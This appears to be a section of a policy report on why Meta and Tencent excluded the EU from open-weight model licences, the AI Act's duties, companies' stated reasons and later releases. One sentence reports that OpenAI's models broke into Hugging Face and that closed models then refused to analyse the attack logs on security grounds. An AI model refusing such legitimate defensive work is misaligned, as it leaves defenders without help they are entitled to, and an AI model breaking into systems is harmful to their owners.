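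Meta reused this wording for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model it released is multimodal, so this time the clause covered the entire family. That may be how the idea of a general ban arose. That idea is nearly accurate for Llama 4, but European developers could still build on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and the small Llama 3.2 models.

### Tencent's territorial licence

Tencent (2025) begins its licence for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator released in September 2025, with a notice in capitals that the agreement "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent grants rights only in the "Territory", which it defines as the rest of the world.

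This restriction depends on the place, not on who the user is. A French illustrator can use the model while living in Tokyo, but a Japanese company can't use it in its Paris office. There is no general exception for people who use finished products. The ban also covers the model's output, so a picture made legally in Tokyo can't be displayed in Paris. (Elsewhere in the licence, Tencent says that it claims no rights in the output, so it would probably have to treat such a display as a breach of contract.)

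The restriction also applies to anything other developers build from the model. Tencent's definition of a derivative includes modified versions of a Hunyuan model and new models trained to imitate one. A developer in Canada who fine-tunes a Hunyuan model can add their own terms but can't offer the result in the EU.

Tencent had put the same notice on Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a 3D object generator, in January 2025 and on the HunyuanVideo licence in December 2024. The use policy attached to the Image 3.0 licence is dated 5 November 2024 and bans use outside the Territory, so the exclusion probably goes back at least that far.

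Tencent gives no reason in the licence for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. The choice of places is weak evidence of its motive. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and South Korea's parliament passed its own AI law only in late December 2024, after Tencent had already excluded the country. Tencent could have been anticipating the Korean law, but that wouldn't explain the UK. All three places have strict data protection laws, but so does Brazil, which Tencent didn't exclude. Copyright may also be the reason, because none of the three lets commercial AI developers train on protected works without restriction.

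### Why Meta offered its largest model and withheld smaller ones

Meta's releases are better evidence than Tencent's because Meta withheld some of its models from the EU but not others. If it had been trying to avoid the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, it would probably have withheld the models trained with the most computation.

| Model | Release | Above 10^25 operations? | Takes images? | Could EU companies build with it? |
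|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 11B and 90B | September 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Probably not | Yes | No |

Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold. For the largest Llama 3.2 model, a generous estimate assumes that Meta trained all 90 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

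6 × (90 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^24

Scout and Maverick both fall below the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, so either would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than twice as many as Meta reported.

Meta therefore offered European companies the one model in the table that was clearly in the upper tier, and withheld smaller ones that were probably below it. All the models it withheld accept image input, and training compute does not predict which models were withheld.

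Meta's release of the 405B model in the EU doesn't show that Meta thought the systemic-risk duties were easy to meet. The model duties were still a year away, and Meta would have until August 2027 to meet them for that model, so offering it in the EU placed little burden on the company at the time.

But Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 also came out before August 2025 and could have had the same extra time. That extra time can explain why Meta offered the large model, but not why it withheld the small ones.

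Data protection law is a better explanation than the AI Act. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, Axios traced Meta's complaint to the GDPR, not the AI Act. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* also attributed the decision to privacy law. The dispute was about training on users' posts, and ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 model card* records that Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with its assistant.

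This explanation doesn't fully explain why Meta kept offering text-only models, since written posts contain personal data too. Meta may have thought photographs of identifiable people carried more legal risk, but neither the licence nor the FAQ mentions this. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are in the EEA but not the EU, yet the clause leaves companies there free to use the models. Meta's lawyers knew the difference, since the licence mentions the EEA elsewhere.

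The clause would also probably not solve a problem with training data. If Meta had trained unlawfully on Europeans' photographs, refusing to license the finished model to a Berlin start-up would not undo that. Withholding the models might have limited Meta's exposure to further complaints. It might also have been meant to pressure regulators, since the clause harmed European developers while letting Meta's other customers keep selling in Europe. This is speculation about motives, but it fits the clause's design at least as well as concern for Europeans' privacy does.

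IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested another cause, the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements. The Act's model duties were four months away when Llama 4 came out, so they could have been an extra reason to keep the clause. They are unlikely to have been the original reason, because Meta had used identical wording the previous September and the Act's basic duties also apply to text-only models.

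So the systemic-risk tier almost certainly didn't cause Meta to exclude the EU from its licences. The comparison is much weaker evidence about later decisions, because a company that ignored a duty that was still far off might still respond to one backed by fines.

### How Meta and Tencent dropped their exclusions

Both companies changed course in the summer of 2026. On 6 July, Tencent (2026) released the language model Hy3 to developers "worldwide" under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, the April preview had geographical restrictions that hindered its adoption.

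Tencent didn't mention the old exclusion or explain the change in its announcement. On Tencent's Hugging Face page for the model, a user in the EU thanked the company for "listening to the feedback". Tencent has since started working with Cafe24, an e-commerce company, to offer Hy3 in South Korea, so the change wasn't only about Europe.

Three days later, on 9 July, Meta removed a ban on EU developers using multimodal models through its hosted API, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), an entry in a tracker of companies' terms. That change didn't affect downloadable weights. But on 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as multimodal and licensed under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists where people can deploy it as "Global".

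*Optime 30B*, a modified version of Muse Glimmer, comes with a description of the training data that still includes "information from Meta's products and services", so Meta doesn't seem to have solved its data protection problem by leaving out its users' data. More likely, the law became clearer, as GovAI's researchers found for language models in general, or Meta had a stronger commercial reason to accept the risk. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, summarises a report that Meta was trying to win developers back from Chinese competitors.

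The dates fit poorly with the claim that the AI Act caused the exclusions. Both companies introduced them before the model duties began. Tencent dropped its exclusion for Hy3 four weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days after that power took effect. If the companies had excluded the EU because they feared the duties, they should have become more cautious as the fines approached.

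Meta had already accepted the duties for another model, Muse Spark. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), one of the documents the Act requires, gives 8 April 2026 as the date its Irish subsidiary placed the model on the EU market.

The open-source exemption may have made the change in licensing a little easier. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters per token and would need about 79 trillion training tokens to reach the upper tier. Muse Glimmer would need about 56 trillion. Both are therefore probably below that tier and could qualify for the exemption under Apache 2.0. But that licence is popular with developers everywhere, so choosing it isn't good evidence that the exemption mattered.

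The older models haven't automatically become available in the EU. Meta still explains the EU restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 on a page that also lists Muse Glimmer. Likewise, releasing Hy3 under a new licence doesn't change HunyuanVideo's licence terms.

### Whether an excluded model is on the EU market

A developer who keeps a model off the EU market has no duties under the Act for that model. A licence that excludes the EU might keep published weights off that market, but the developer can't control what other companies build with them.

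The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as being on the EU market if its developer supplies it to a company outside the EU and that company builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The original developer is the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. If the developer has excluded the EU in this way, the company that built the product becomes the model's provider. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way.

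Tencent's licence seems to pass this test. Meta's clause probably fails it, because Meta expressly allows companies outside the EU to sell products containing the models to Europeans. When the Boston company sells its app in Berlin, Meta would probably still be the provider of the Llama model inside it. Meta would then have a provider's usual duties, and the same 2027 deadline would apply if the model reached the EU market before August 2025.

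The Commission doesn't require providers to retrain older models like these, or make them unlearn data, if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps.

Meta's clause is a poor way to escape the AI Act, which is another reason to doubt that this was its aim. However, Meta wrote the clause before the Commission published its guidelines and may have expected a more lenient reading of the Act.

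A licence on the weights also does not apply to the developer's own products. If the developer offers Europeans a chatbot that runs on the model, it has itself placed the model on the EU market, even if nobody in the EU may download the weights.

### If a European company uses the model anyway

If a Dutch company built HunyuanVideo into a video-editing service, using the model in the Netherlands would breach Tencent's licence. The company would probably also become the model's provider under the AI Act. The guidelines cover a slightly different case, in which a model is first supplied outside the EU, but the same reasoning should apply because Tencent has excluded the EU and the Dutch company has brought the model there.

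It would then have to document how Tencent trained and tested the model, and summarise data it has never seen. A company that heavily retrains a model legally available in the EU has much lighter duties, because the Commission limits its paperwork to its own changes. The guidelines contain no similar limit for a company that brings in an excluded model, so a company that takes legal advice would choose a different one.

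The Dutch company couldn't rely on the open-source exemption either. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms don't include geographic exclusions, but a licence that grants no rights to anyone in the EU can hardly qualify. Both companies' licences also have a disqualifying user threshold, which is 700 million a month for Meta and 100 million for Tencent. Tencent also forbids using a model's output to improve competing models.

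Losing the exemption doesn't matter to a developer who stays out of the EU, because an effective exclusion removes more duties than the exemption does:

| Duty | With the open-source exemption | With an effective EU exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Lifted below the upper tier | None |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Still apply | None |
| Systemic-risk duties | Apply in full to upper-tier models | None |

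Excluding the EU is therefore the only way for the developer of a very large model to publish weights without taking on the systemic-risk duties. A developer put off by those duties can still publish the weights for users outside the EU if it is willing to give up European customers and keeps the model out of its own European products.

### What an exclusion achieves in practice

As well as excluding the EU in its licence, Meta blocked access from the EU to the official Hugging Face download pages for its Llama 3.2 multimodal models, as Durner found in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. This kind of block doesn't affect copies that other people upload. One such copy of Hunyuan 3D 2.0 on Hugging Face still carries Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025).

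Europeans sometimes come across these models without looking for them. ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, had made a Hunyuan model available by default. In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on the ComfyUI forum, Arunderan, who lived in the EU, didn't know whether it was legal to use the model, post the videos on YouTube or sell them.

Other users saw little point in the release. CyborgPaloma, in *License...?*, quoted the territorial clause and called the licence "predatory". Even so, Tencent reported more than three million downloads of its open 3D models from Hugging Face, though the figure doesn't show how many were in Europe.

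How much an exclusion matters probably depends on the user. A hobbyist in Lyon who runs the model at home faces little risk, since Tencent's licence sends disputes to courts in Hong Kong and Meta's sends them to California, and neither company has much to gain from suing an individual. It also isn't settled that copyright protects model weights. The exclusion matters more to a start-up, because investors and large customers check the licences of the software it relies on. The exclusion mostly stops European businesses from building products, while private use continues.

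A licence clause that excludes the EU can help the developer even if nobody enforces it. The Commission's test is whether the developer clearly ruled out use in the EU, and the guidelines don't require the developer to pursue people who ignore the ban. Regulators might be harder to persuade if the developer knew its model was popular in Europe and did nothing, but they would have to judge that case by case.

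A licence that excludes the EU is a poor outcome for the EU if the model is dangerous. European companies lose the right to build on the model, but criminals in Europe can still get a copy, and the original developer has no duty under the Act to assess the risks or report serious incidents. When a company keeps a hosted model out of the EU, people there who want to misuse it at least have to get past the company's access controls.

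## What developers say about regulation and openness

Developers whose licences exclude the EU rarely explain why in the licence. They give their reasons in press statements, open letters and launch announcements. Meta blamed data protection law when it withheld open-weight models from European developers, but didn't mention regulation when it kept its most advanced model closed everywhere.

### How much a stated reason is worth

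A company can gain from blaming a law, because the complaint puts pressure on regulators. It may also keep a commercial reason private to avoid annoying customers or informing competitors. But a self-serving statement can still be sincere, since a company that finds a law confusing has good reason to say so in public.

How far a statement should change an outsider's mind depends on how likely the company would be to make it if it were false:

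odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the law was the cause ÷ chance of the statement if it wasn't)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a law caused a decision. If the company would blame the law 90% of the time when it was the cause and 60% of the time when it wasn't, its statement raises the chance to only 39%. If the statement is awkward to make, so that those figures are 60% and 10%, it raises the chance to 72%. (All these figures are invented.)

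Three tests help to tell strong statements from weak ones:

- Does the statement name a specific duty? A vague complaint could be about almost any law.
- Was it costly to make? A company is less likely to invent a reason that embarrasses it or loses it customers.
- Did the company's conduct follow? A developer that says a rule makes release impossible, and then releases, has weakened its own case.

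The table sorts the main statements by the reason given and applies the first test.

| Reason given | Who gave it | Does it name a specific duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable European regulation | Meta, July 2024 | Only in Meta's later explanation, about training on personal data |
| Inconsistent European regulation | Meta and other companies, September 2024 | Partly, about training data |
| Legal uncertainty in the Code of Practice | Meta, July 2025 | No |
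| The risk of "premature restrictions" | More than 270 companies and organisations, from July 2026 | No |
| American limits on training data | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, August 2026 | Only in general terms |
| Security and performance | Alexandr Wang of Meta, October 2026 | No, and it doesn't blame regulation |

### Meta's complaint about data protection

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama model from the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that this followed a dispute over training data. In May, Meta had announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had briefed regulators months earlier and sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications about opting out. Regulators told Meta to pause the training in June and sent it dozens of questions a couple of weeks later.

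Meta's explanation is more believable because the company said it would launch the model in the UK, where nearly the same law applied but it reported less uncertainty. A Meta representative complained that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. So Meta was objecting mainly to how regulators applied the GDPR, and less to its content.

The statement meant that Meta would lose European developers to competitors, but it was also useful in Meta's argument with the regulators who had stopped its training. Two months later, the Llama 3.2 licence excluded EU developers from the same kind of model that Meta had said it would withhold.

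Meta's decision is probably the best-documented case of a developer withholding open weights because of a law. But the dispute was about training data, so it would have arisen for a closed model too, and Meta still published the weights for everyone else.

Meta repeated the complaint that September in an open letter with companies including Ericsson and Spotify. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes the letter's criticism of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" and of data protection authorities for creating "huge uncertainty about what kinds of data can be used". Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, pointed out that the signatories didn't explain what was inconsistent, and that Meta was the only big name in AI among them. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, suggested web scraping as an example. The GDPR doesn't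 make clear whether it is legal, so national authorities have reached slightly different conclusions.

The letter adds little to Meta's July statement. Companies gave up little by signing it, and signatories like Ericsson and Spotify weren't deciding whether to publish the weights of a leading model.

### Why Meta refused the Code of Practice

Meta's next major complaint was about the AI Act. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the model duties began, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the Code of Practice. He gave two reasons, "legal uncertainties for model developers" and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also cited a letter from more than 40 large European businesses asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to the fuller text of his statement in *AI Act*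 (2026), a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant or mention open weights. If Meta had objected mainly to the Code's requirement for safeguards that withstand retraining, he could easily have said so.

Meta could have signed part of the Code, because the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused that chapter and the ones on transparency and copyright, so it probably objected to more than the safety duties.

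Companies outside the Code can expect closer scrutiny, but Meta's refusal also spared it some commitments and added to the pressure for a delay. Meta has stuck to its refusal, but its releases don't fit Kaplan's forecast so well. He shared the businesses' concern that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Less than nine months later, Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market. The launch shows that Meta could operate under the rules, though it doesn't prove that they had no effect.

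### Why other developers signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories in addition to xAI. Several publish weights, including Mistral, Google and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. No large Chinese publisher of open weights has signed.

Germany's Aleph Alpha explained its decision in *A Signature and a Stance*, where it praises the Code for its transparency, its lighter demands on small providers and its preference for dialogue in enforcement. It also expects the Code to provide legal certainty, which Kaplan thought the Code lacked. Aleph Alpha was partly praising its own work, since it had contributed to the drafting.

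Aleph Alpha welcomes transparency towards public authorities and the companies that build on its models. The open-source exemption removes the duty to provide documentation to these two groups. Aleph Alpha says it was already publishing detailed documentation, so the exemption would probably have saved it little.

Aleph Alpha's signature is weaker evidence of how developers view the duties on the most capable models. MLex's *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* reported that the company would endorse the provisions on transparency and copyright. A company whose models fall below the systemic-risk tier can support the Code without taking on any of the safety duties.

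Mistral is a better test, because it publishes large models that may be in that tier. Its position on regulation has shifted several times:

- In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued against regulating models at all. Willison (2023) quotes his comparison with the programming language C: governments ban malware, not the language people write it in.
- In March 2025 Mensch thought that the Act might have been premature but that regulation was "in a workable state" and wasn't Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.
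- By July 2025 Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported, and Mistral signed the Code.

Mistral has said less than Aleph Alpha about why it signed. In a policy paper, Mistral AI asks the EU to remove overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act, define the thresholds for systemic risk, and have standards and guidelines ready before new rules apply. It also proposes that public bodies in strategic sectors favour European suppliers, and a company hoping to sell to European governments has a commercial reason to be seen following European rules.

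These requests are more specific than anything in Kaplan's statement. Mistral complained about the rules but kept publishing weights, including those of Mistral Large 3, which is evidence that the rules don't strongly deter open release. The same may not be true for American companies, because Mistral can't easily leave its home market and openness helps distinguish it from larger rivals.

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google says it hopes the Code will give Europeans access to good AI tools, but worries that the AI Act and the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Meta made much the same complaint but refused to sign, while Google signed, so a company's criticism of the rules is a poor guide to how it will respond to them.

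### Meta's reasons for closing and reopening its weights

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights, breaking with its Llama policy. The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. The outlet suspected a commercial motive, since publishing the weights would have given away technical advances while Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals.

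On 10 August Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay the same day, he blamed American regulation for giving foreign laboratories an advantage. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn translated parts of the essay in *Meta开源最强AI模型，扎克伯格向OpenAI和Anthropic发起挑战*, an article by 鲍 (Bao). Zuckerberg argued that American laboratories face extra limits on training data, and that US policy has to reduce this friction if American open models are to lead in the long run. He also opposed restricting access to foreign open models.

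Like Meta's 2024 complaint, this one is about training data, so it isn't a reason for the company to choose open over closed release, or the reverse. Zuckerberg also made the complaint while announcing an open release, so the limits can't have prevented one.

Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the company's reason as "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Meta also acknowledges that open weights "carry their own considerations", so it had given the model extra safety training and checked it against the release thresholds in its own safety framework. The announcement doesn't mention any law.

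Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology because of security and performance.

This explanation was awkward for Meta, which makes it somewhat more credible. It is hard to reconcile with wanting everyone to have the best models, or with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta had blamed European rules in 2024 and 2025, so it could have done so again. That it didn't is some evidence that the AI Act wasn't the main reason.

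That evidence would have been stronger a year earlier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model providers, and a company outside the Code might not want to advertise that it plans its releases around the law. The "security" concern could also be partly legal, because the provider of a systemic-risk model has to show that the risks of an open release are acceptable. "Performance" is vaguer, and may mean that Meta doesn't want to give away a competitive advantage.

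Some journalists saw a link to the AI Act anyway. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) described the open-source exemption as rewarding the split between an open weaker model and a closed stronger one. Kitson's article has a subheading about the new model taking advantage of exemptions. Neither journalist claims that the exemptions motivated Meta.

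Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. Meta released it under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it free, and the Commission rejects licences that reserve some commercial uses. The model may also be too large. It uses 42 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the systemic-risk threshold at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9) ≈ 40 trillion training tokens

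That is about as many as Meta reported for one of its Llama 4 models. If Meta had been aiming for the exemption, it would have done better to use Apache 2.0, as it did for the much smaller Muse Glimmer. Keeping Muse Wonder closed doesn't reduce its duties under the Act either.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published a joint letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and a count of more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

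The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that many outside researchers will find faults that a single company would miss.

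They ask policymakers to fund computing power and shared datasets, protect the legitimate use of distillation, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They don't mention the AI Act or any other law. Officials in Washington were debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models at the time, so "restrictions" probably refers to bans rather than safety duties.

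On safety duties, the letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas the EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess harms before they happen. Early assessment matters most for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

Most of these companies gave up very little by signing. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when people run more models. Google and OpenAI are harder to explain this way, since they mostly sell access to closed models but signed within days. Meta also signed, but by October it was keeping its most advanced model closed, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will release.

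The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, and 11 of them also signed the letter: Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Bria, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER. These companies evidently think they can support open weights and still accept the EU's duties. Not all of them have open models in the systemic-risk tier, though, so for some, doing both involves no trade-off.

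Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He agreed that they widen access and increase competition. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models would be exempt.

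Amodei disagrees with the signatories mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. The case that wide access favours defenders is stronger in cybersecurity. Axios reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

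Unlike the letter, Amodei's proposal names a specific duty. It would cost Anthropic less than many of its competitors, because Anthropic sells closed models and already tests them. Cheap open models could reduce Anthropic's profits, although Amodei says protecting the company from competition has never been his goal. He would use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier.

### The prediction about California's SB 1047

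In 2024, critics of California's SB 1047, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, warned that the bill would badly damage open release. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions, and to be able to shut their models down. The critics argued that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

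This objection concerns a specific duty, and lawmakers responded by amending the bill so that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. Many critics still objected to developers' responsibility for modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the critics' prediction was never tested. The EU's systemic-risk duties are the closest thing to a test.

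## Releases since the EU duties began

Since August 2025, developers have published open-weight models with more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, some of them after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. If the AI Act affects what developers publish, these releases should show some sign of it.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| | If the exemption attracts open release | If the upper-tier duties deter it |
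|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More open models just below 10^25 operations | Fewer open models above 10^25 |
| Licences | More free licences below the line, with no charge for access | No particular change |
| Availability in the EU | No particular change | Large open models skip the EU more often than small ones |

The first row can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. If a developer shrinks a planned open model from 1.2 × 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24, there is one more open model below the threshold and one fewer above it, so both predictions come true. Licences and availability are better tests because each hypothesis makes a prediction about them that the other doesn't.

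Both hypotheses are also about change. A pattern that already existed before August 2025 is weak evidence for either.

### The main releases

The table covers the best-known open-weight developers, with one model from each of the main Chinese families. "Upper" means the systemic-risk tier.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Licence | Likely tier | Can EU companies use it? | Developer signed the Code? |
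|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 1 trillion | Modified MIT | Lower | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | Lower | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | Apache 2.0 | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | February 2026 | 744 billion | MIT | Probably lower | Yes | No |
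| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 397 billion | Apache 2.0 | Lower | Yes | No |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Lower | Yes | No |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | Muse Model License | Uncertain, perhaps upper | Apparently | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | About 1 trillion | Unconfirmed | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own | Uncertain | No known exclusion | Yes |

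None of these models has a known licence term that excludes the EU, so the third prediction of the deterrence hypothesis fails so far. Signing the Code is also a weak predictor of open-weight release, since both signatories (OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon) and non-signatories (Meta and the Chinese developers) published weights.

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. If it had released the model a week earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI either thought the duties would be a small burden for this model or cared more about its launch date than about the extra time. The Apache 2.0 licence probably qualified the model for the exemption, but OpenAI already documents its closed models for the EU, so it had little to gain from the exemption.

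### Whether open models cluster below the threshold

Most of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, so their training computation depends on the active parameters, not the totals in the table above. The developers' own figures give these estimates for initial training:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 | Tokens reported | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
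| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 14.8 trillion for its V3 base | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours. At 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per chip-hour, that is also about 3.0 × 10^24.

All four are below the threshold, and three are at less than a third of it. A developer cutting a training run to stay in the lower tier would have no reason to cut it that far.

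The largest models released since the duties began, among those with published figures, used much less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released a year before the duties began. This is weak evidence of deterrence, because developers had found a design that needed less compute before the duties applied. DeepSeek published V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, in December 2024. American export controls also limited Chinese laboratories' supply of chips.

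Later models may have crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, according to *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026), so it would reach the threshold if trained on about 30 trillion tokens. GLM-5 was trained on nearly that many, so Ergo could easily be in the upper tier. In *Podcast #21* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert describes Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as much bigger than Ergo.

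### Licences have moved away from the exemption

If developers valued the exemption, they should have been adopting free licences as the fines approached. Several American developers did the opposite.

In the longer transcript in Lambert's *Interconnects* (2026), his co-host Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, says that other developers switched to open licences when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Now, he says, "everyone is switching to these revenue-gated licenses". He exaggerates, since Lambert replies that Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines still use very open ones. But the order of events fits poorly with the exemption hypothesis, because developers moved towards free licences before the model duties applied, apparently to match a competitor, and some moved away again once the Commission could impose fines.

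The licences for Ergo and Muse Spark Open both set terms that depend on a company's revenue. According to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026), a company can run Ergo internally or build it into a product for free, but needs a deal with Amazon if it sells access through an API and has more than $20 million in revenue. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports the same threshold for Meta's licence, measured as gross revenue over 12 months.

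Meta's licence also requires products built on the model to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and it bans using the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. The Commission might accept both conditions, but the clause on hosting companies disqualifies the model from the exemption.

So Amazon and Meta gave up any chance of the exemption for these models. If the models are in the upper tier, a free licence would have brought no legal benefit, because the exemption was never available. If they are in the lower tier, each company chose to keep its hosting terms even though this meant more documentation.

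Brand doubts that Amazon will earn much from Ergo licences. Amazon may care more about who else sells the model. It offers Ergo on Bedrock, its own hosting service, and AI Founders points out that the licence lets Amazon control competition from other hosts. Amazon calls its terms an "open-weight license", so it doesn't seem to be seeking open-source status.

### How Meta divided its models

Meta published some Muse models and kept others closed, all within seven months of 2026:

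| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Published under Apache 2.0 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on 1.2 | Published under the Muse Model License |

Meta stopped publishing weights with Muse Spark, its first model that customers might choose over its rivals' best. Muse Spark was also the first product of Meta's new Superintelligence Labs and the company's first model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the earlier Llama 4 Maverick scored only 18 points at launch on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model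 has reached the AI frontier*, reports that Muse Spark came fourth on one index with 52 points, five behind the leaders.

In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, which it had distilled from Muse. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta took more than nine weeks to do so, and by then it had already surpassed that model twice, with Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, considered 1.3 better than any Chinese model.

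This resembles the staged release that the Code of Practice suggests. But Meta hasn't signed the Code, and the delay gave it about two months in which nobody else could host 1.2.

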